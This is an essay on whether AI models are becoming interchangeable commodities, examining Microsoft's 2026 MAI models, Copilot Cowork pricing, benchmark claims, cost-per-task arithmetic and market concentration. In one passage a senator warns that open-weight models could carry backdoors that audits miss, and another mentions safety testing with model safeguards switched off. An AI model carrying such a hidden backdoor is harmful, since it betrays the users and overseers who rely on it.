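Microsoft started charging for Cowork by use because some customers were running hundreds of tasks a week. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot and agents, said in Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) that Microsoft had ruled out an unlimited plan after running tests. According to the same article, Microsoft was considering a cheaper model for Cowork, either a version of DeepSeek V4 that it had tuned itself or another open model. The model would be optional and would run entirely on Azure, so customers' data would stay in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had already added safeguards and tried to reduce the model's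 bias, and it expected to announce its choice within weeks.

On the same day, Microsoft promised customers that a model called Cowork 1 would also arrive within weeks. It described Cowork 1 as a secure, tuned model that would handle everyday tasks at much lower cost and avoid "model bias". The two descriptions match so closely that Cowork 1 was probably Microsoft's name for whichever open model it chose. Foley calls Cowork 1 a Microsoft-developed model, which could still be true if it was a DeepSeek model that Microsoft had altered.

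Microsoft apparently looked beyond DeepSeek. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft evaluates different open models for Cowork* reports that the Cowork team was testing a wider range of open models, and that this put pressure on the teams building MAI models.

Of everything Microsoft did in 2026, this plan fits the commoditization claim best. If Microsoft only wanted to replace its suppliers with its own models, the Cowork team would have had little reason to test a Chinese competitor's model two weeks after the MAI launch. A team that sees models as interchangeable would test it in search of the cheapest one that was good enough.

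Microsoft may not have gone through with using DeepSeek in Cowork. In a letter his office published in late July, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote that the company was still considering it, though he may have been relying on the June news reports. He warned that Chinese open-weight models could contain backdoors that audits might miss. Microsoft is one of the US government's largest technology suppliers, and Cotton wrote that companies doing business with the government should not risk security for profit.

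The record of Cowork releases still described Cowork 1 as "coming soon" in late August. Microsoft's list of Copilot announcements up to 17 November includes neither Cowork 1 nor DeepSeek. The list gives only headlines, one of which covers several new Cowork features, so Microsoft could have released the model without announcing it separately. If it didn't, the cheap model it had promised within weeks was still unreleased five months later.

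Microsoft was already selling a DeepSeek model in Foundry when Axios published its report. In Foundry, a customer's developers deliberately choose the model. In Cowork, Microsoft would be putting its own name on a product that includes a Chinese model, which is politically riskier even if the model is optional. Adopting an open model can therefore carry political risk for Microsoft even when the model is free to download.

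### The July replacements

On 7 July Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun using MAI models for some Excel and Outlook requests that it used to send to OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Wheatley's summary, a person familiar with Microsoft's strategy said the company was worried about the cost of the leading models. It had moved "tens of thousands of prompts", while Copilot handled many millions every week. Wheatley does not say what period the smaller number covers. If it also covers a week, 90,000 prompts out of 5 million, for example, would be less than 2%.

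*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) similarly reports that Microsoft was using MAI models where they were cheaper or where customers needed their data to stay in a particular place. OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic. Microsoft was also testing its transcription model in Teams and introducing its image model in Bing and PowerPoint, but it was using OpenAI's image model in Cowork.

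OpenAI continued to work with Microsoft after Bloomberg's report. Two days later, Microsoft announced that the two companies had optimised GPT-5.6 together for its office applications, and that the model would be the "preferred model" for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Later that month, according to *The model picker*, Microsoft gave all eligible business customers access to a set of OpenAI models that OpenAI runs itself, unless they opted out. Anthropic also kept supplying new models, starting with Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

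Wheatley's headline that Microsoft is "ditching" its partners' models is therefore exaggerated. The July changes were a small start, and they are better evidence that Microsoft is replacing those models than that models are becoming commodities. They do show that Microsoft thinks it can change the model for some requests without making the product worse. An employee who clicks a button in Excel may not know or care whose model responds. The model is interchangeable for that request, but Microsoft benefits rather than the employee.

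### Seven more models in November

Microsoft announced another seven MAI models on 17 November at Ignite, its autumn conference, including a cybersecurity model, two coding models and an image model. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presents them as an answer to customers' rapidly rising spending on tokens. Microsoft compares several of them with a named OpenAI or Anthropic model, stating how close each comes in quality and what fraction of the rival's price it costs.

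Microsoft sells its models much as a pharmacy sells generic medicine, by putting them beside the leading models and pointing to the price. If customers accept the comparison, they will start to see the leading models as overpriced versions of the same thing. This sales approach is the clearest sign that Microsoft's entry into the market could help commoditize its suppliers' models, as well as replace them in Microsoft's own products.

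But a low price is weak evidence of Microsoft's long-term aims, because a new seller with less capable models has to charge less than the leaders whatever it hopes to do later.

Microsoft also seems to be concentrating on particular jobs. Its model site still listed MAI-Thinking-1, the June model, as its option for complex reasoning, and Microsoft had added Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot six days before Ignite. So it was selling cheap models for common, well-defined work while still buying some of the most capable models from other companies.

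### What customers cannot easily swap

Nadella's promise that any model can be replaced applies least well to models that a customer has trained deeply on its own work. In June he agreed that such training was possible only with MAI models. It normally requires access to a model's parameters, which explains why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are excluded but not why open-weight models are.

Microsoft has not kept strictly to that limit, since the system it helped Unilever build runs on tuned open-weight models. Still, a company trying to make all models interchangeable would not normally steer its most committed customers towards its own models.

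The bundled subscriptions also do not fit well with commoditization. A company that pays one fee for software, security and AI does not see a separate price for the model. Only Microsoft can compare the model makers' prices, and it can keep what it saves by using cheaper models. A company that already pays for Copilot has less reason to buy an assistant from Anthropic or OpenAI, even if it prefers theirs.

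Nadella defended the E7 bundle by saying that customers who buy an agent immediately need security, monitoring and a safe place to run it, and would otherwise have to chase "five different things". He also said that including some usage in a fixed fee helps customers budget. Both points are reasonable, but neither reduces the advantage the bundle gives Microsoft. Shelton, who advises companies on Microsoft licences, suggests in *Meter Made* (2026) that E7 may be a bet that the winners in AI will be those who control where models run, even if others make the best ones.

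Microsoft competes in this way against Anthropic's own product. It says that Copilot Cowork cost 30–40% less per prompt than Claude Cowork connected to Microsoft 365, with both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its staff did 125 runs in all, covering twelve kinds of prompt. They calculated Copilot's costs from internal records and Anthropic's from public prices. The figures include usage charges but not the monthly Copilot licence. Since both products used the same model, any saving had to come from the harness, the handling of data or the pricing.

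Microsoft has also made it easier to switch to Cowork from Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Customers can upload plugins (packages of instructions and connections to other software) that they made for Claude Cowork, and Microsoft converts them automatically. They can write their own instructions for Cowork in ordinary text files, which should be fairly easy to take elsewhere. Tasks that Cowork starts when a particular email or Teams message arrives would be harder to move, because they depend on access to the customer's Microsoft accounts.

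Other companies' agents can get some of that access through Work IQ, the data layer of Microsoft 365. Foley reports that since 16 June Microsoft has charged customers when an outside agent uses it. Cowork users also pay to retrieve this information, so the charge alone doesn't show that Microsoft is favouring its own product.

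## Tests of whether cheaper models can replace leading ones

Switching to a cheaper model saves Microsoft money only where that model does the work well enough, which is also the test of whether models are a commodity. Microsoft's own tests suggest that cheap models can now do much routine office and coding work. The evidence is much weaker for long, difficult tasks, where small differences in ability can determine whether the job gets done.

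### MAI-Thinking-1 against Claude Opus 4.6

The reasoning model Microsoft launched in June equalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at programming on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. It lost a separate blind test that covered general tasks. At the launch, some news sites confused the two tests and wrote that the model had equalled Opus 4.6 at programming in blind tests, as in InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026).

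Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes the blind test. Raters hired through the data company Surge AI compared pairs of answers to 1,276 English requests, such as questions, brainstorming and summaries. They checked each answer for accuracy, completeness and style, then chose the one they preferred overall. MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% of its comparisons with Opus 4.6, tied 5% and lost 52%. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model, it won 49% and lost 45%.

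Raters found MAI-Thinking-1 more concise than Opus and liked its style better, but they thought Opus was better at following instructions and getting facts right. The margins were small. Someone who mostly wants help with brainstorming might not mind the cheaper model. But a company replacing a model needs to know how often the losing answer was unusable, which a preference test doesn't measure.

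The coding benchmarks gave mixed results. The two SWE-Bench tests ask a model to fix problems in existing software, and Terminal-Bench asks it to complete tasks by typing commands. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 80.8 | not reported | 80.2 |
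| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

Microsoft took the scores for rival models from the companies that made them, which may have used different software and settings. It also ignored Terminal-Bench's time limits when it tested its own model, which can only have helped that model's score.

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), the public announcement, highlights the closest of these results, calling the model "toe-to-toe" with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. It mentions that raters preferred the model to Sonnet 4.6 but omits that they preferred Opus 4.6 to the model.

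Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's best model when Microsoft launched MAI-Thinking-1 on 2 June. Lushbinary's *Microsoft MAI-Thinking-1 vs Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) dates Opus 4.8 to 28 May and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 23 April. Microsoft could hardly have repeated all its tests in the five days after Opus 4.8 came out, but a customer choosing a model in June could already buy both newer models. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, a review of the launch, notes that MAI-Thinking-1 was strongest in mathematics and trailed its rivals in graduate-level science and in coding done by agents.

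Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, is stronger evidence for substitution than Microsoft's model is. It beat Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released a few months earlier, on two of the three benchmarks and came within a point on the other. Any cloud company can run Kimi K2.6, so Opus 4.6 already had a substitute for this kind of work that Microsoft neither made nor controlled.

### Small models trained for one job

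Nadella told Stratechery that a 5-billion-parameter model had matched a 500-billion-parameter one for Land O'Lakes, but he gave no measure of the outcome, number of test cases or cost. The example shows that Microsoft and the customer were satisfied, but outsiders can't tell how close the two models were or how they handled unusual requests.

The difference in size may also exaggerate the saving, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses 35 billion at a time. If the 500-billion-parameter model used the same proportion, it would use about 17.5 billion. A small model that used all 5 billion of its parameters would then need a bit less than a third of the computing per token, rather than a hundredth.

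Microsoft has published more about Excel. It took MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model, and trained it further on spreadsheet tasks. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that the resulting model was on par with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks" in live use, and cheaper to run. A small model might be enough because tasks such as sorting a column of invoices don't require a general model's breadth of knowledge.

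The qualifier "most common" matters because, if common tasks make up 80% of requests, Microsoft still needs GPT-5.6 or a similar model for the other 20%, and a reliable way to identify those requests.

MAI-Code-1-Flash competes with other small models. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* reports that programmers accepted its suggestions 10% more often than those of GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and that it used 10% fewer tokens in a typical request. Acceptance by working programmers is more convincing than a benchmark score, provided that the models received similar requests. But this result shows one cheap model replacing another, so it provides little evidence about whether cheap models can replace leading ones.

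Nadella drew a broader conclusion in July, saying that MAI models were outperforming general-purpose frontier models "in many use-cases while using a fraction of the ..." (ITPro, *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*). His method is to write tests for a particular product and train the model until it reaches the right balance of quality and cost.

A model trained this way will nearly always improve on the tests that guided its training, so the result means more if the final comparison uses cases the developers set aside. The Unilever team, which built its own benchmark, had the same problem. Nadella's answer is to keep adding each day's failures to the tests, which should help with problems that somebody notices.

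Training a small model also has a fixed cost. Suppose a company spends $200,000 on it, including staff time, and saves five cents a request. It needs four million requests to recover the money, and may have to retrain the model if the task changes. Replacing a leading model this way suits Excel, with its enormous number of users, much better than a department that runs a task a few hundred times a month.

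### The November coding and security models

Microsoft made its boldest comparisons at Ignite in November. Microsoft AI said that MAI Code 2 reached 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5%. These figures average four benchmarks. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, gives the separate results, from which the last column follows:

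| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | MAI Code 2 as a share of Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | 106% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | 107% |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 93% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | 97% |

The average matters less to a company than the results on tasks like its own. A company whose work resembles Terminal-Bench would do better with the cheap model, but one whose work resembles SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov associates with complex tasks across a whole codebase, would see a quarter fewer tasks succeed.

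Microsoft is fairly open about the limits of its coding models. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes them as built for "everyday enterprise coding tasks", and TrustList's *MAI Code 2* reports Microsoft's warning that it has not yet tuned them for fundamental science or very long agent tasks. TrustList also describes a test in which 258 people compared the visible parts of programs without knowing which model had made them. They preferred MAI Code 2's work to a rival's 64% of the time.

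Opus 5.5 was a reasonable choice of rival. When Anthropic released it in September, it beat the company's more expensive Fable 5.1 on important tests of agents, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. But the headline coding figures leave out the newer Fable 5.2, which Microsoft was already offering in Copilot. They also leave out the GPT-6.2 versions of Sol and of Astra, OpenAI's strongest line of models. Both were out by the day after Microsoft's announcement, when Aleinikov (2026) compared them in *GPT-6.2 Astra & Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*.

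Microsoft did compare MAI Cyber 2 Flash, its security model, with a leading rival. It said the model beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark called CyberGymE2E at less than 2% of the cost per task. This is the most impressive of the November claims because a small specialized model beat a top general model instead of just coming close. The result applies to one kind of security work, and it may depend on which version of Astra Microsoft used, because OpenAI's public models have safeguards that can stop them from completing such tasks.

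### What a completed task costs

A price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. One model may use more tokens than another, or fail more often, and somebody then has to pay for another attempt or do the work by hand. If failed attempts can simply be repeated, and each has the same chance of success, then

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

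*微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026) reports Microsoft's costs per attempt, which can be combined with the pass rates above. Microsoft calculated its own model's cost at a promotional price that, according to Aleinikov, will double after 17 May 2027, so the table shows the cost at both prices.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $0.309 | 63.2% | $0.49 |
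| MAI Code 2, full price | $0.618 | 63.2% | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.761 | 64.1% | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.306 | 65.3% | $9.66 |

MAI Code 2 is far cheaper than Opus with or without its discount, but most of its cost advantage over GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the discount. At full price, an attempt would cost 81% as much as one with Sol, up from 40% with the discount, if OpenAI didn't change its own price.

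The smaller MAI Code 2 Flash compares even less well on cost without its discount. On three of the benchmarks, it solved 61.0% of tasks, compared with 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and cost 65% as much. Removing the discount would double its price, making it about 30% more expensive than Luna.

Using more tokens can offset part of a model's price advantage. At the promotional rate, MAI Code 2's tokens cost a quarter as much as Sol's, but an attempt costs about 41% as much. If both models had a similar mix of input and output tokens, MAI Code 2 must have used roughly 60% more tokens per attempt.

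Opus, by contrast, probably used about two and a half times as many tokens per attempt as MAI Code 2, since its tokens cost eight times as much and each attempt cost twenty times as much. Microsoft tested the models at their highest reasoning settings. Customers can choose a lower setting for Opus, which might cut its cost a lot without making it fail many more tasks.

Model makers are reducing token use as well as prices. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, but Franzen reports that the company estimates typical work costs about 40% less, because the new model also needs fewer tokens. Prices can also change with the length of the input. GPT-6.1 Sol normally costs half as much as Opus 5.5, but Aleinikov (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*, calculates that the gap shrinks to about 6% for inputs over 272,000 tokens.

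So far the example has assumed that a failure costs only another attempt. In practice, a model that fails a task will often fail it again, and a person has to step in. Suppose each failure takes a programmer an hour, at $100. A hundred tasks would then cost about $3,711 with MAI Code 2 at its promotional price, $3,666 with Sol and $4,101 with Opus. The price of the models hardly affects these totals, and Sol's is the lowest because it fails slightly less often. The difference between Sol and MAI Code 2 is too small to mean much, but it shows that a 60% saving on models can be worth little when a programmer has to fix the failures.

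On work like SWE-Atlas, Opus would be the cheaper of the two models with known scores. If attempts cost the same as they do on average, a hundred such tasks would cost $4,881 with Opus and $5,721 with MAI Code 2. Opus is cheaper on this work when a failure costs more than about $42. On the average of all four benchmarks, a failure would have to cost more than about $286.

*GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier Sol model from independent tests. It recommended Sol for routine changes and high-volume work, and Opus for confusing bugs and unsupervised jobs where a bad run could waste a lot of time.

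### Trying the cheap model first

A company can use a cheap model for some tasks and an expensive one for others. It can use a router to predict which model each task needs, or it can give every task to the cheap model first and pass only the failures to the expensive one. The second method, often called a cascade, wastes some attempts by the cheap model but doesn't depend on predicting which model a task needs.

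If MAI Code 2 tries every task and Opus gets the 36.8% that fail, the average cost per task, based on Microsoft's figures, is $0.309 plus 36.8% of $6.306, or about $2.63. That is 42% of the cost of using Opus alone. This cascade should also solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone, because Opus still gets every task that MAI Code 2 fails.

This depends on noticing the failures. Benchmarks come with tests that show whether the code works, but most office documents have no such tests. If a company's checks catch only half the failures, its average cost drops to $1.47, but 18% of its tasks come back wrong without anyone knowing. Cheap models are therefore easier to substitute in programming than in, say, legal summaries, even if they are equally good at both.

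A cascade is also less threatening to the makers of leading models than it sounds. In this example, the cheap model completes 63% of the tasks, but about 88% of the money is still spent on Opus. Anthropic would lose nearly two-thirds of its revenue from this customer but keep its price, because it would handle only the tasks the cheap model had failed.

The saving can disappear if the two models are close in price. At full price, trying MAI Code 2 before GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $0.90 a task, compared with $0.76 for going straight to Sol. Microsoft's best opportunity is therefore to take routine work from very expensive models. It has much less to gain against rivals that also sell cheap ones.

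### The model and its harness

All these comparisons assume that a company can swap one model for another. Ben Thompson doubted Copilot Cowork in June because he believed, more generally, that the integration that matters is increasingly between a model and its harness. He had also heard that changing models in GitHub Copilot was not as easy as the menu made it look.

The reason is how companies train agents. During training, a model attempts tasks using the tools in a particular harness, and whatever leads to success becomes more likely. It learns when to search a file, how to word a command and what to do after an error in that harness. A different harness may name its tools differently, return results in another form or require the model to ask permission more often. A company that switches models can usually connect the new one without trouble. MAI-Thinking-1, for instance, accepts requests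 in a format that many developers already use. But instructions written around how the old model behaved may suit the new one badly, and the company may find out only when tasks start to fail.

MAI-Thinking-1's results are consistent with this. Microsoft trained it for software work with two tools, one for running commands and one for replacing text, and did not train it on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. It nearly equalled Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, where it had those two tools, but was 19 points behind on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft AI attributes the Terminal-Bench score to general ability carried over from other training.

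Nadella replied that Microsoft's single harness can serve many makers' models, but he added that the MAI models train in that harness "by default". So Microsoft's models are trained in the harness where they will be used, unlike its rivals' models. Nadella had accepted the same logic for hardware earlier in the conversation, when he said that a company shouldn't build AI chips without also building a model because "you kind of have to co-design" them.

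This matters for the November results, because Microsoft tested the models in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. MAI Code 2 may have beaten Opus 5.5 on two benchmarks partly because it was tested in Microsoft's own tool. A fairer test would run each model both in Copilot and in Anthropic's Claude Code. If Opus did much better in Claude Code, customers would be choosing between combinations of model and tool, and the models would be less interchangeable than they appear from the scores.

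The same results also give Nadella some support. Opus 5.5 had the highest average of the three models in Microsoft's harness, so the harness can't have handicapped it too badly. Microsoft also found that Anthropic's own model cost less per prompt in Copilot Cowork than in Claude Cowork. One harness can evidently serve several models well enough to sell, but the results don't show that it serves them all equally well, which it would have to do for the models to be a commodity.

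Nadella also mentioned using models together instead of replacing one with another. His favourite feature in GitHub Copilot lets one model check another's work. This is useful because models make different mistakes, so a customer would buy two models together and would gain little if they were identical.

### Where cheap models fall short

The gap between models can be wide on hard tasks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated attack on a well-defended computer network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the difference reflects ability rather than refusals.

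Microsoft says its small model matches the GPT-5.6 generation on common Excel tasks. AISI didn't test any MAI model, but a company would have little reason to expect that success in Excel to carry over to a task on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero.

Small differences between models matter more on long tasks because errors accumulate. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, they will complete a five-step task 95% and 86% of the time, a difference many users would barely notice. On a hundred-step task, they will succeed 37% and 5% of the time. Real agents can often find and fix their mistakes, which reduces this effect, but the model that is better at each step is probably better at fixing mistakes too.

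The tests therefore support replacing leading models with cheaper ones for common spreadsheet requests, routine code changes and narrow jobs whose results someone can check. Microsoft's SWE-Atlas scores are evidence against doing so for complicated work across a large program, and the company's own warnings exclude scientific research and very long agent tasks.

The range of work that cheaper models can do keeps growing. By June an open-weight model could do about as well as Opus 4.6 on the coding benchmarks, and by November Microsoft's cheap model was ahead of Opus 5.5 on two of them. A model maker can keep charging a high price only for work that cheaper models can't yet do, so it has to keep finding more such work. If Microsoft achieves its aim of matching each leading model within three to six months, its suppliers would have about that long to earn back what they spent.

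## Prices, switching and market shares among model makers

If model makers have only a few months before cheaper rivals catch up, this should affect what they charge and earn. In a commodity market, four things are usually true:

- Prices stay close to the cost of supplying one more unit.
- Buyers switch as soon as another seller is slightly cheaper.
- Sellers earn thin margins.
- No seller keeps a lead for long.

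These signs can mislead. A model maker may charge several times what it costs to serve its customers and still lose money, because it spends heavily on training its next model. Two makers may charge the same price because they compete fiercely, or because neither wants to start a price war.

### List prices in late 2026

Model makers charge separately for input, which is everything the customer sends, and output, which is what the model writes. On 17 November OpenAI set the price of its strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the company's top model. The DeepSeek prices below are from July, and those for OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, are from OpenAI's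 September price list.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Fable's output costs 46 times as much as DeepSeek's and 80 times as much as Luna's. Luna is a closed model, so open-weight models are not the only cheap ones.

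The top of OpenAI's range has become more expensive since the early summer, when GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, while the middle has become cheaper. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price of $4 and $20 that it had been charging for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September both companies were charging $10 and $50 for their best models. Forkast, a news site, called this a calculated move to avoid a price war while both prepared to go public. Both have since cut those prices by 20%, so any truce was loose, but their prices match again. Wheat farmers also charge the same price, but they have to accept the market price, whereas each of these companies sets its own.

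The matching prices also hide large differences in what customers pay for a finished job. OpenAI says that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. Even if OpenAI chose a test that favors its own model, a token is clearly not a standard unit, because the amount of work it buys varies by model.

Customers gain little by shopping around for the same closed model. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison page on ModelIndex, shows OpenAI, Amazon and Azure all charging the same basic price for Astra. Microsoft owes OpenAI no share of its Azure sales of Astra, so it could charge less unless their contract forbids it. It has chosen, or agreed, to keep the full margin, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Microsoft wants every model to be as cheap as possible.

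### Cheaper ability, larger bills

AI can get cheaper while customers' AI bills rise. The price of any fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4 fell to a thousandth of its original level in two years.

Other estimates are lower. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year, or about 170-fold over two years. The figure from Demirer and colleagues probably overstates how far the price of equally useful work has fallen, because it is based on the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score, and makers can train small models to do well on benchmarks.

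Customers have used the savings from cheaper models to buy better ones. In 2025 the average price paid on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, stayed at about $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the year, the median ability of the models customers used, on an index that combines several benchmarks, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

Agents also use far more tokens. Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps require 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens of input, and twenty steps require 210,000, nearly four times as many.

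Suppose a company once paid $30 per million tokens for a leading model and used 1,000 tokens per question, including the answer. An equally capable model now costs a thousandth as much, or 3 cents per million tokens. But the company now gives Fable 5.2 a job that takes 100 steps. ModelCompare's *Claude Fable 5* assumes that a typical agent step uses 12,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, each step costs 9.6 cents for input and 2.4 cents for output.

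| Purchase | Average price per million tokens | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question to a leading model, before | $30.00 | 1,000 | $0.03 |
| The same question to an equally capable model, now | $0.03 | 1,000 | $0.00003 |
| An agent's job with a leading model, now | $9.52 | 1,260,000 | $12.00 |

The question now costs a thousandth of what it did, but the company's typical purchase costs 400 times as much as before. Anthropic charges a discounted rate of 20 cents per million tokens for repeated input, so if 11,000 of the input tokens at each step are repeats, the price of the job falls to about $3.40. That is still more than a hundred times the price of the original question, although the job may replace days of human work.

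Competition explains much of the fall in the price of old abilities, since many makers can now supply them. Customers' rising bills show that they will pay for new abilities that only a few makers can supply.

### How buyers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues' study provides the best evidence on what customers buy. It combines two sets of data. The first is prices and usage figures up to December 2025 published by OpenRouter, which software developers use to reach hundreds of models through a single account. The second is records of companies' use of models on Azure from July 2023 to June 2025.

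Two of the four authors, Tadelis and Peng, work at Microsoft, and Fradkin works at Amazon as well as Boston University. Both companies sell access to many makers' models. Outsiders can check the OpenRouter figures, but not the Azure ones. The journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only the OpenRouter data.

Several companies often host the same open-weight model, so the paper measures sensitivity to price by comparing these hosts' prices and sales. It allows for each host's usual popularity and for daily changes in demand for the model. The estimated price elasticity is −1.11, which means that a host that cuts its price by 1% sells about 1.11% more tokens.

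That is a weak response for a supposedly identical product. A farmer who asked 1% more than the market price for wheat would sell almost nothing. Hosts also charged very different prices for the same model. They differ in speed, reliability and data policies, so customers may pay more for one of them. OpenRouter's software picks the host for some customers, partly by price, so customers' own sensitivity to price could be even weaker. If customers don't treat two copies of one model as interchangeable, they are unlikely to treat two different models that way.

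The estimate does not cover closed models, because nearly all sellers of a given closed model charge the same price for it. Some of the extra sales a host gains by cutting its price come from rival hosts, so total demand for AI must respond less to a general fall in price than the estimate suggests. The paper concludes that cheaper tokens probably don't increase total spending in the short run.

This matters for Microsoft because it receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue. If the market-wide elasticity were −0.5, for example, halving prices would increase usage by about 41% and reduce revenue by about 29%. If prices halved because models needed half as much computing power, customers' total use of computing would also fall by about 29%, which would hurt Azure once the shortage ended.

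The long run may be different. Companies take time to find new uses for AI, and usage has grown enormously as prices have fallen. The paper says its estimates don't rule out a much larger response over several years.

### Who switches to what

Customers switch quickly to a newer model from the same maker. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, earlier that month, and it gained many users without visibly taking them from other models.

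Demirer and colleagues looked only at the 20 days before and after each release, so they could have missed slower switching or been misled by some other event. But OpenRouter makes it very easy to change models, so any customers who stayed with Anthropic probably did so because they preferred its models.

Fradkin's earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), notes that when products differ in ways that matter to customers, a maker can charge more than its rivals and still sell a lot. It adds that limits on computing capacity may stop any one maker from taking the whole market.

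On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most companies that used several models still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model. The paper interprets this as companies trying out other models rather than relying on several.

However, OpenAI's models were almost the only widely used ones on Azure during those two years, so many of these companies may have been choosing between two OpenAI models. The figures are therefore weak evidence about switching between makers. They also cover a period before the number of Microsoft customers building with several providers' models grew rapidly in 2026.

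### Short leads and lasting leaders

Individual models lose popularity quickly. In December 2025 the ten most-used models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had been available in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each spent part of the year as the most-used maker.

Which model is best also depends on the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted in September by Willison (2026), put Anthropic's Fable 5.1 five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its general index. On its coding index, Astra equalled the older Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. In November Anthropic's own results showed Fable 5.2 leading on most tests but behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on automating business processes. Less than a week after Microsoft added Fable 5.2 to Copilot, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had set a record on a test of scientific research.

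The leading makers change much less often than the leading models. Between April and December 2025, the number of companies selling closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten, while the number offering open-weight models grew to 75.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Du finds that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is equivalent to going from about two equal sellers to nearly five.

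Markets for particular uses are more concentrated. Demirer and colleagues found concentration scores of between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing on OpenRouter, and nearly 8,000 for translation. A company that wants a model for one job may therefore have fewer popular choices than one would expect from the overall figure. But translation was one of the cheapest uses, at an average of 17 cents per million input tokens. Even a popular seller of translation evidently can't charge much, presumably because customers have plenty of adequate alternatives.

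### What the makers earn

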